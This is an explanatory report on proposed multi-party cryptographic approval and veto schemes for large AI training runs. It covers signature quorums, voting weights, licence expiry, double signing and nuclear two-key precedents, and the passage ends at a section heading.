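# Enforceability of multi-party approval and veto schemes for frontier AI training compute

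## What a multi-party approval scheme would control

Under a multi-party approval scheme, a very large AI training run could start only with the permission of several governments or other parties. In most versions, the parties would give permission through digital signatures, which the AI chips would check before starting work. No such scheme exists. The schemes are a response to rivalry between states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without credible assurance that competitors will do the same. A shared power to stop a run might supply some of that assurance.

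### Training runs and the chips behind them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially extends one. A program feeds the model examples, measures its errors, adjusts the numbers inside it (the weights), and repeats this over enormous amounts of data. The size of a run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-2.

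Work on that scale needs many specialised chips at once. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. A group of 25,000 would finish in about four months. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers usually put them in one data centre with very fast links between them.

Governments look at computing power, or "compute", as a point of control because of this physical bulk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies three useful properties of compute. It is detectable because a cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs a large building, heavy cooling and many megawatts of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once, whereas anyone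 can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time to get an upper limit on the FLOP they performed. Production is also concentrated in a handful of firms, which makes all three properties easier to exploit.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is computing there. Detectability also depends on the usual practice of training in one place, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes recent methods that make it more feasible to spread a large run across hardware in different locations.

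Because compute can be counted, a law or treaty can apply special rules to training runs above a set threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither required developers to get permission before a run, a step that approval schemes would add.

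A compute threshold is only a rough measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that restricting large training runs is an imprecise way to reduce risk. Much of the danger may come from later changes to a finished model or from how people use it, and better algorithms will probably let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. They still think a limit on large runs may be easier to agree on and verify than more precise rules, even between states that have little trust in each other. An approval scheme has the same weakness, because a harmful model could come from a run below the threshold even if the scheme worked exactly as intended.

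### How several parties can sign at once

A digital signature ties a message to a private key. The signer creates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that anyone may have. One formula turns the message and the private key into a signature. Another takes the message, the signature and the public key, and returns "valid" or "invalid". Changing a single character of the message makes the signature invalid, and producing a valid one without the private key would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

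In an approval scheme, the message would describe the permitted work. It might include a digital fingerprint of the training program, a limit on total FLOP, the chips involved and an expiry date. Without an expiry date or a single-use number, an operator could reuse an old approval for a new run.

The simplest way to require several signatures is to store every approver's public key in the chip and have it count the valid signatures on each request. If the chip requires every approver's signature, each approver has a veto. If it requires only k of n signatures, the rule is a quorum, and one approver's refusal does not necessarily block a run. Another way to get the same result is to split one private key into shares so that only a large enough group of holders can sign.

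The mathematics is well understood, and checking a signature takes little computation. A valid signature proves only that someone with access to a private key approved one exact string of data. It doesn't prove that the person understood the request, acted freely or was the rightful holder of the key, or that the chips later did the work the string described.

### The main proposals

Sastry and colleagues describe a "start switch" for large runs, controlled by several parties or by a third party. The parties would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" on how large amounts of compute are used, and modified chips would begin processing a workload only once all parties had signed it. The proposal covers risky inference jobs (the running of finished models) as well as training. They warn that an arrangement that stops one reckless actor also gives each veto holder great power over technical progress.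 Approvers must also know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be commercial secrets, so they suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing the data behind it. They regard the whole scheme as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

Belfield proposes multi-party control as part of a larger treaty, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet agreed safeguards. In the third of four phases, members could require new chips to carry security features, including a check that all parties have cryptographically approved a workload before a large run begins. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. The immediate concern is smuggling, since a chip diverted to a forbidden buyer is of little use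 for frontier training without the approvals. The check would also support joint decisions about which runs are acceptable.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more general device. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that monitors the traffic going in and out and can enforce agreed rules on it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. One possible rule is that certain training runs need an operating licence, a time-limited signed permission, which all or a majority of a set of governments might have to sign. Petrie and colleagues present multilateral control of new runs as an option if milder measures, such as verified reports of how much compute a state has used, fail to calm a dangerous rivalry.

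Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states might govern the rules themselves. Assemblers would place the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, in each guarantee processor. The processor would then accept a new set of rules only if every approver had signed it. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, so that owners could not keep using an outdated version indefinitely. If the approvers failed to agree on a new set, a smaller group of them could extend the current one.

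### Three kinds of veto

The proposals all give parties vetoes, but over different things. Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, gives each party a veto over individual training runs. Petrie and colleagues do the same when a licence names a particular run. A state that objects to a rival's next model can then refuse to sign for it without affecting anything else.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, each approver can veto rule changes. The effect of this veto depends on the rules already in force. If they forbid every run above the threshold, an approver can preserve the ban by refusing to sign any change that loosens it, as long as the scheme renews the ban whenever the rules expire. If they allow such runs, an approver can block stricter rules but cannot stop any of the runs.

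A licence for general use of the chip creates a veto over access to compute itself. Petrie and colleagues describe it as in effect a remote off-switch, because the chip stops or falls back to a limited set of harmless tasks when the licence expires without renewal. This is far more drastic than a veto over one training run, because most AI compute serves people who are using finished models, and a refusal to renew would affect them too. Nearly the same cryptography can also reverse the distribution of power. If a licence from any one of several states is enough, any of them can keep the chips on and none can switch them off alone.

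### Schemes among states and schemes for firms

A government can also require its own companies to get permission before they train. Belfield expects that domestic rules could grow from advance notice of large training runs into risk assessments and eventually into approval by a regulator, as already happens with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Such a regime needs no special chips because the state can enforce it with inspectors, courts and penalties. It could still use shared keys, and Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing control between regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

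When the parties are states, no authority comparable to a domestic court stands above them. The state that wants to train may own the data centre, police the territory around it and hold one of the keys. This makes enforcement harder than it is within a country. Enforcement through the chip is most attractive here because it could partly substitute for a court.

Proposals for international agreements seldom combine legal and technical controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, compares eight of them. Four include approval by an authority before training, and three include licences that a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would check. Only one includes both. Approval by an authority also need not be multi-party, because a single body can give it. A state's influence over a training run then depends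 on its place in that body, and it holds no key of its own.

### How far the idea has come

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) gives the most detailed ratings of technical readiness. It reviews 20 mechanisms and rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari rates multi-party cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest rating, which is for conceptual proposals without a clear path to implementation. Ansari reports that no prototype exists and sees the mechanism's main use in a multilateral treaty.

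The rating applies to the complete system, and several of its parts are rated higher. Ansari rates chip-level off-switches and treaty-grade remote attestation (signed statements by a chip about its identity, firmware or workload) as "requires R&D", and describes commercial attestation on existing chips as a near-term basis to build on. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the public literature, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret work by chip makers or governments could be further along.

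The review lists four open questions, only some of which are engineering questions. The first is key management, which covers where each approver keeps its private key and how the others replace a key that is stolen or lost. The second is what happens when a signatory does not answer, whether because of obstruction, a change of government or a broken connection. The scheme needs a default for that case, and either choice favours someone. The third is who the signatories should be, a political question that no protocol settles. The fourth is delay. Belfield notes that frontier runs are rare and that companies plan them long in advance, so a wait of some days before the start might be tolerable. But large runs also break down and restart, and requiring new signatures at every restart would be much more disruptive than approving the whole run once.

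### The central claim and its conditions

All these designs are meant to ensure that no training run above the threshold happens without the required consent. Seven things have to be in place for this to work in practice.

- The voting rule is sound. The signatures it demands correspond to the consent that the parties meant to require, and it has a workable default.
- The key holders are independent of one another. Three keys under one government's control are worth one. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with several representatives would have reason to make them vote as a bloc.
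- The chips run large workloads only with a valid approval, even when the owner has them in a laboratory and wants to defeat the check. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their device is feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.
- The run matches its approval. Approvers sign a description, and an operator might run something else or cut one large run into pieces that each appear to stay under the threshold.
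- Coverage, the share of the world's relevant chips that is subject to the scheme, is close to complete. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. That includes chips that manufacturers sold before the scheme began and chips in states that never joined.
- Someone detects a violation in time. A run may last only months, and its product is a file that the developer can copy.
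- The parties are willing to join, to comply and to act against one that cheats.

A multi-party approval scheme would need detection and response because its designers do not expect the voting rule, the keys, the chips, the matching and the coverage all to be perfect. Aarne and Petrie think that some inspection would remain necessary even with rules built into the hardware, because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection without supervision. Strength in one part of the scheme also cannot make up for a gap in another, so even a flawless voting rule would govern only half of the world's chips if the scheme reached only half of them.

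The conditions also differ in what could make them true. Some are design properties, which follow from the voting rule, the cryptography or the hardware, given stated assumptions. For example, suppose a chip starts a large run only with valid signatures from both State A and State B. If each state has kept its private key secret and the signature check works, State A alone cannot produce an approval that the chip will accept, however much it wants the model and whatever it promised.

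A compliance-dependent property holds only if people or states behave in ways the design cannot compel. State B's refusal prevents the model from being created only if State A does not train it on chips without the check. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by resuming production of uncontrolled ones. They add that this would give the others time to react, but the design cannot compel them to do so.

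## Approval, veto and quorum: what the voting rule decides

A chip that checks signatures needs a rule for which combinations of signatures are enough. Simmons's *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* calls this rule a concurrence scheme, which lists the groups of participants who can together trigger the controlled action. Simmons specifies security separately, as the highest acceptable probability that a group not on the list can trigger the action anyway. Good cryptography can bring that probability close to zero, but it cannot correct a list that gives power to the wrong groups.

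### Approvals and blocking groups

Suppose a scheme has n approvers with one key each and a quorum of k. An approval is any k valid signatures on the same request, and an approver has a veto if the others cannot reach the quorum by themselves.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) presents the check as a short program. The program computes a digital fingerprint of a proposed update to the chip's rules, then goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips signers who are not on the list of approvers or have already been counted, and accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures. Skipping duplicates prevents one approver from being counted more than once, but a government that controls three approved keys can still provide three valid signatures.

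The program has no category for abstentions. It treats a state that objects the same as one that is still deliberating or has lost its key, because in each case a signature is missing.

A request that needs k of n signatures is blocked once n − k + 1 approvers refuse, because at most k − 1 can then still sign. Blocking a request takes three refusals under a 3-of-5 rule, two under a 4-of-5 rule, and one under a 5-of-5 rule. With equal votes, a single approver therefore has a veto only if k equals n.

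Ansari treats all-party and majority approval as a single mechanism because the proposals have a similar goal. But with five governments, one objector can stop a training run under all-party approval, whereas it takes three under majority approval.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, warns that individual vetoes can paralyse a group whose members distrust each other. His method splits a secret key into n pieces, any k of which can recover it. By adjusting k and n, a designer can decide how large a majority must be to act and how large a minority must be to stop it. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height, but two points determine the line. For larger k, the method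 uses a curve that takes k points to determine (a polynomial of degree k − 1).

Ordinary locks could do the same job, but clumsily. A cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present needs 462 locks, one for each group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. A split key is far more compact, but it produces one ordinary signature that does not show who took part. States that want a record of who approved a run would do better with separate signatures.

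### Weighted votes

Approvers can have different numbers of votes. Let n now be the total number of votes and k the number needed to approve a request. A state with w votes can block a request alone if the remaining n − w votes are fewer than k, so it needs at least n − k + 1 votes to do so.

In their appendix on voting rules, Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block a request as n − k, which is one too few. Suppose there are ten votes (n) and a request needs seven (k). A state with three votes cannot block the request alone, because the others still have seven, so it would need four. The error does not affect their argument, but a treaty that copied it could leave a state without the veto it was promised.

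Weights can also let one party approve alone, which would defeat the purpose of a multi-party scheme. In an example from Shamir, a company's cheques need three points. Ordinary executives hold one point each, vice-presidents two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A state can veto but not approve alone if it holds at least n − k + 1 votes and fewer than k. In the ten-vote example, that means four, five or six votes.

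A single set of voting weights can reproduce quite complicated rules. A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, the Council would reach the same decisions if each permanent member had seven votes, each elected member had one, and a resolution needed 39 of the 45. A member would need 45 − 39 + 1, or seven, votes to block a resolution alone.

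### Two kinds of mistake

Raising k, the number of approvals required, makes it less likely that approvers' mistakes will let a dangerous run proceed, but more likely that they will block a safe one.

In a hypothetical scheme, five approvers judge independently. Each approves a dangerous run with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how well governments judge training runs. If all five must sign, a dangerous run passes with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, and a safe run passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

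For a 3-of-5 rule, the calculation has to include the cases in which three, four or five approvers sign. If each signs with probability p, the probability of approval is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three signers from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With p = 0.2 the result is 0.058, and with p = 0.9 it is 0.99.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block | Chance that a dangerous run passes | Chance that a safe run passes |
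|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.99999 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.9995 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.99 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.0067 | 0.92 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.59 |

Unanimity lets through roughly one dangerous run in 3,000 but blocks four safe runs in ten. The 3-of-5 rule lets through about one dangerous run in 17 but blocks fewer than one safe run in a hundred.

The better voting rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous. A 4-of-5 rule then has lower expected losses than a 3-of-5 rule if a wrong approval is more than about 140 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Unanimity has lower expected losses than the 4-of-5 rule only if the ratio is above about 5,000. People who think a frontier model could cause human extinction would easily accept a ratio that high, but people who expect accidents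 on an ordinary industrial scale probably would not.

Repeated requests weaken all of these rules. If a developer can submit the same dangerous run ten times and the approvers make independent mistakes each time, the chance of at least one approval under the 3-of-5 rule rises to 45%. This is an upper estimate because real approvers would remember earlier refusals, but a developer could also change the request slightly each time.

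### When approvers are not independent

The figures above assume that approvers err independently, but they might all read the same safety report, written largely by the developer. Suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases the report is so misleading that all five sign, and that in the remaining cases each errs independently with probability 0.11. Each approver still wrongly approves about 20% of dangerous runs, but a dangerous run now passes a unanimous vote with probability 0.10, around 300 times as often as before. It passes a 3-of-5 vote with probability 0.11, so requiring two more signatures barely helps.

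Commercial secrecy could make this problem worse. If every approver receives the same short summary of a run, any omission affects all of them. Having separate teams run their own tests would restore some independence, but it would also give more people access to the model.

If c of the n approvers collude to sign whatever happens, a run needs only k − c signatures from the other n − c. With two colluders among the five, a 3-of-5 rule requires only one more signature, and a dangerous run passes with probability 0.49. Under unanimity, the other three would all have to approve the run by mistake, which happens with probability 0.008.

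A scheme among states will often contain one approver like this from the start, because a state that wants to train a model may hold one of the keys. If it always signs its own requests, the 3-of-5 rule becomes 2-of-4 and the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run triples to 0.18. Excluding the applicant and still requiring three signatures from the other four would lower that chance to 0.027.

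Approvers can also collude to refuse. Under unanimity, a single refuser can stop every run. Under the 3-of-5 rule, two permanent refusers cannot stop a safe run by themselves, but the run then needs approval from all three others and passes only 73% of the time.

### The default when nobody agrees

Much can depend on what happens by default when a vote falls short. For example, an on-site inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it, whereas one under the nuclear test-ban treaty goes ahead only if enough states vote for it.

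Chip engineering limits the choice of voting rule. Petrie and colleagues point out that a remote off-switch can only work reliably if the chip's operating licence expires. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block any order to stop. The approvers can therefore only sign for computing to continue, and they stop a chip by withholding its next licence.

Suppose N states can issue licences and a chip needs k of them to run. Stopping the chip then takes refusals from N − k + 1 states, which is all N if one licence is enough and only one if every state must sign. Lowering k therefore makes it harder for a small group to shut down others' chips, but also easier for a small group to keep its own running. A 3-of-5 rule treats the two sides alike, since it takes three states either to keep a chip running or to stop it.

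Ansari reports that schemes requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before disabling a chip exist only as concepts. Counting licences would be easy, but proving that every state had refused to issue one would be much harder. Petrie and colleagues note that showing a licence proves it was issued, but that proving the absence of a licence is more difficult. Petrie and Aarne think that proving an approver had not signed an update would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key. The same difficulty applies to licences, so if any state can license a chip, each of the others has to trust that no secret licence exists.

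A refusal also takes time to have an effect. With three-month licences, an owner who has just renewed can keep computing for three months. The cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier, which needs about four months for 10²⁶ FLOP, could do three quarters of the work in that time.

Shorter licences reduce the delay but burden operators more, particularly if they keep their data centres off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, one-way links that let information in but not out. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the requirements for such devices, Dalrymple (2025) proposes updating the rules far more often, about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A chip could check signatures that often, but several governments could hardly reach a unanimous decision in ten minutes, so they would have to let a smaller group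 sign or agree on emergency rules beforehand.

### Expiry, extension and the hostage problem

Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement requires unanimity to change the rules, sets expiry dates, and makes extensions easier to approve, perhaps by majority vote. If the approvers agree on neither new rules nor an extension, the chips lock down.

Aarne and Petrie start from unanimity because it protects states from each other. If a supermajority could change the rules, it could slow down a type of chip or model that one rival mainly uses, or pressure a leading developer into sharing its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block such changes, which would give them vetoes in practice. Smaller states could share a seat as a bloc. Aarne and Petrie also see an argument for supermajority rule, since some states might want to be able to restrain a single powerful country, especially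 if those states do not know which country that will be.

A clock in each device enforces the rules' expiry date, and the approvers can choose how long each version of the rules lasts. The earliest versions might last only a month because they are likely to contain bugs. Later versions could last longer, and the period could shrink again if AI development sped up.

Aarne and Petrie also consider voluntary updates, in which owners prove which version they run and other states threaten to retaliate if an owner falls behind. If chips can return to older versions, an owner could prove it has the new rules and then switch back. If they cannot, a state could wait until everyone else has updated and briefly be the only one able to break the new rules.

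If the rules expire before the approvers agree on new ones, every device locks down, so any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature (the hostage problem). The danger is greatest if that approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign, shut down everyone else's chips and keep computing.

If a majority can extend the current rules, a single approver can no longer threaten a lockdown. With five approvers, three would have to refuse the extension to force one. One approver can still block any change to the rules, and any three who like the current rules can keep them indefinitely by extending them and refusing changes. With only three approvers, two can still threaten the third with a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, because a group could use it to demand a fairer distribution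 of benefits or more safety.

Making extension very easy allows secret double signing. Suppose one signature is enough to extend the rules, and all the approvers sign stricter rules after learning of a new risk. One approver could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its own data centres. The extension would be valid, and nothing in the chips there would reveal that newer rules exist.

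### Conflicting approvals and absent approvers

Double signing, in which a party signs two conflicting approvals, is a general problem for quorums. Two approvals conflict if they should not both be in force, for example if they set different rules for the same period or approve two runs that would each use up a compute budget meant for one. The owner chooses which messages reach a chip, so each chip may receive only one of the two approvals.

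A large enough quorum can prevent conflicting approvals. Suppose each approval needs signatures from k of the n approvers. Any two groups of k must share at least 2k − n members, because together they have 2k places and only n approvers to fill them. If at most f approvers are willing to sign conflicting documents, and 2k − n is greater than f, then at least one shared member will not sign both, so two conflicting approvals cannot exist.

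A large quorum is also easier to obstruct. If f approvers are absent or refuse to sign anything, n − f remain. They can still reach the quorum only if k is at most n − f. Substituting this largest possible k into the earlier condition gives

2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

Four approvers with a quorum of three can cope with one bad or absent approver. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and won't sign conflicting approvals. If one approver disappears, the other three can still act. With only three approvers, a quorum of two would let two conflicting approvals go through if one approver signed both, while a quorum of three would let a single absence stop everything. Coping with two bad approvers takes seven in total and a quorum of five. The same limit applies to computer networks that must keep working when some machines send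 contradictory messages.

Aarne and Petrie's arrangement needs fewer approvers because it treats rule changes and extensions differently. Suppose there are n approvers, of whom up to f may be dishonest or absent. All n must sign new rules, but only m must sign an extension of the old ones. A secret extension that conflicts with new rules would therefore need m approvers to sign both, which is impossible if m is greater than f, since only dishonest approvers would do so. Absent approvers cannot prevent an extension if m is at most n − f. Both conditions can hold whenever n is greater than 2f, so three approvers with m = 2 can cope with one bad one.

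The drawback is that any absent approver blocks all changes to the rules. Suppose each of five approvers is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, because of a political crisis or a technical failure. All five would then be available only 77% of the time, while at least three would be available more than 99.8% of the time. The scheme could nearly always keep its existing rules, but it would often have to wait to correct them.

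Aarne and Petrie discuss two other defences against double signing. Chips could prove which version of the rules they run and refuse to return to an earlier one. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run the old version on them in a secret data centre. Each approver could also keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and never issues two for the same period. As long as the hardware was secure, even a dishonest approver could not double sign. They leave the details of such a system to further research.

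### Fallback rules and rules that can only loosen

A lockdown would be less serious if chips could still run a limited set of harmless tasks, which Petrie and colleagues propose as baseline rules. The baseline could permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and specific tasks that authorities had approved in advance, such as running a well-tested model. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights because nobody could later take these uses away.

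If most chips that run finished models could operate under the baseline, a state that vetoed by refusing to sign would mainly affect research and development. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could make extensions unnecessary. They also think it might persuade more states to accept a quorum instead of unanimity, since a state that disliked new rules could go back to the baseline. Major powers would still be unlikely to accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

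A baseline is reassuring because it is permanent, but this also makes it hard to design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline leaves little to govern, while a very strict one is almost the same as having none. Developers could not fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. Advance approvals carry a similar risk, because people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. The scheme would also have to prevent individual states from granting themselves such approvals, or they could undermine the common rules. For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne expect a baseline to be very difficult to include in early devices.

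A ratchet is a rule that lets later changes only loosen restrictions. The simplest version makes updates voluntary, so that owners install only those that give them more freedom. Owners don't have to fear that a future majority will add surveillance or ban a legitimate use. But the approvers cannot force anyone to fix a security flaw or accept new limits when evidence of danger appears.

Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet being useful after a serious AI accident. Governments might pause frontier research and introduce new chips that forbid all workloads above a moderate FLOP threshold. They would first use these chips to run approved models, then add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe. Almost all existing chips would be unrestricted at first, so governments would need some other way to enforce the pause.

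### Changing the quorum

The approvers may also want to change the voting rule. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could alter the list of approvers or the number of signatures needed. This makes the scheme adaptable, but it also means that a minority's power to block is only as strong as the threshold for changing the voting rule. If four of five signatures are enough for any update, four approvers could sign one that removes the fifth. They could also reduce the quorum to three, after which any three approvers could expel the rest.

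Dalrymple calls for a separate quorum to change the quorum. This would let a scheme start with one or a few governments and add others later without new hardware. However, the founding governments would have to sign the update that reduced their own control, and the chips could not force them to sign.

Requiring unanimity for such changes protects every approver from expulsion, but it also prevents the others from replacing one whose government has collapsed or whose key has disappeared. If n − f signatures are enough, the others can replace up to f missing approvers, but they can also expel up to f unwilling ones. A chip cannot tell a missing approver from an unwilling one. Giving the expelled party a few months to object would not solve this, because the chip's owner could keep the objection from reaching the chip.

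Different decisions can have different voting thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a value within a fixed range. A chip can easily check that a new FLOP limit lies between two numbers, but a promise such as "no future rule will disadvantage a particular state" is much harder to check.

Dalrymple's proposal that updates should be able to permanently rule out certain future policies has the same difficulty. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" in a formal language and write a permanent layer of firmware that enforced the definitions correctly from the start. Even if they succeeded, the parties that control the rules might choose not to limit themselves.

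### Whose view of risk prevails

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge an important drawback of requiring unanimity to change the rules. Every approver has to agree that a risk justifies a new restriction, so the most risk-tolerant approver determines the level of safety. Adding approvers strengthens protection against abuse but also makes it more likely that one of them will be very tolerant of risk.

This result depends on the initial limit. Suppose three states want to limit training runs to 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP respectively, and each prefers limits closer to its own choice. If there is no limit at first, they can all agree on 10²⁸, but the most tolerant state will veto anything stricter. If the chips initially forbid runs above 10²⁵, the states can all agree to raise the limit to 10²⁶, but the most cautious state will veto anything looser, so the final limit is 100 times lower than in the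 first case under the same voting rule.

A 2-of-3 rule would lead to 10²⁷ from either starting point, because two states would support each move towards it and only one would support a move beyond it. The outcome would therefore depend less on the starting point and on the most extreme member. However, two states could also write rules directed against the third, an abuse that unanimity prevents.

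Requiring unanimous approval for individual runs favours caution, as a strict starting limit does, because a single objection can block any run. Aarne and Petrie take seriously the view that this is good because advanced AI would have global and potentially existential consequences, so perhaps its development should continue only with the consent of all the major parties affected. They find a veto more workable if it covers chips used for research, while chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems, operate under baseline rules.

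Sastry and colleagues are more worried about paralysis. They point to well-intentioned systems where so many people could block decisions that progress stalled even towards the systems' own goals. In a multi-party scheme, one state might veto a training run meant to test a new safety method because it distrusted the developer or wanted an unrelated concession.

For a scheme meant to prevent catastrophes, the strongest option is a strict starting limit that can be changed only unanimously, because neither a single reckless state nor a hostile majority can then loosen the limit or rewrite the rules. But a fixed limit becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce what once took 8 × 10²⁶. To keep risk constant, the approvers would have to tighten the limit regularly, and the most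 risk-tolerant of them could veto every attempt.

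## Shared-key systems already in use

The calculations above assume that each signature is the decision of a separate party that has examined the request. Nobody can test this assumption on AI chips yet, but armed forces, internet engineers and cryptocurrency firms have been running systems that need more than one key, in some cases for decades and in others for years.

### The two-person rule and coded locks

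The United States has a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires at least two people to be present whenever someone has authorised access to a weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. Both must also have passed a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and the military reassesses them periodically. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

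The key slots are too far apart for one officer to turn both keys. The military also relies on screening and training, because the distance does not ensure that the second officer is alert or would ever object.

The two-key rule also leaves the launch decision with one person. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the launch crew's job is to check that an order is genuine. The two keys protect the president's decision from interference, whereas an approval scheme for AI training would split the decision among parties who may disagree.

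Sastry and colleagues cite another nuclear safeguard, the permissive action link (PAL), as a precedent for multi-party control of training, saying that it requires several authorised people to unlock a weapon. The Department of Defense defines a PAL more narrowly, as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. One person with the code can unlock the weapon unless separate procedures require a second person. A PAL is therefore more like an operating licence for a chip than a multi-party control, because whoever has the hardware cannot use it until a distant authority releases the code.

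In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered these locks for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims in order of increasing technical difficulty: stopping a single deranged individual, satisfying the legal requirement of US control, preventing unauthorised use by US or allied troops in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought the last aim could not be met until engineers developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

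Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, the government could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then have the same control as before the locks were installed. The lock's strength thus depended on who knew the code, and the government could change that overnight without changing the hardware.

Even if its code stays secret, a permissive action link (PAL) only delays unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) credits PALs with delaying a deliberate unauthorised detonation. That delay is useful to the US military because its guards have standing orders to recapture a lost weapon immediately. Foreign approvers of a training run would have no such force at the data centre.

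### The disputed launch code

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged that for about 15 years the Air Force kept the code that unlocked its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros. In his account, the Air Force cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch, so it installed the safeguard Kennedy wanted but made it meaningless. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that when the House Armed Services Committee asked about the allegation, the military replied that an eight-zero code had never enabled a Minuteman missile.

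In a rebuttal, Blair (2015) quotes a 1973 technical manual, according to which the code switches were set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". Crews might therefore still have dialled in another number before a launch, but Blair answers that the launch checklist had no step for entering one, and that he and thousands of other crew members remember the zeros staying in place. He also quotes a declassified 1977 official history, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that they could no longer launch independently.

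The passage from the official history matters more than the digits, because if the code was already in the launch centre, the crew did not need one from outside. On that point the evidence favours Blair, although the Air Force has never accepted his account of the zeros.

The Air Force made the change in 1977 because it wanted to employ fewer crew members. Those who remained would have to go on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers on each shift nap. It then needed a real code because only one officer might be awake. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule. If he is right, both safeguards were weak at the same time, and no one could have known this from the written rules. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big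 red button*.

A state that saw foreign approval as a threat to its security would have a similar motive to install a signature check and then leave a working key with the operator. The other parties would have to inspect how the state had set up its chips, because the published design would look the same whether or not the operator held a key.

### Thor: a key for each government

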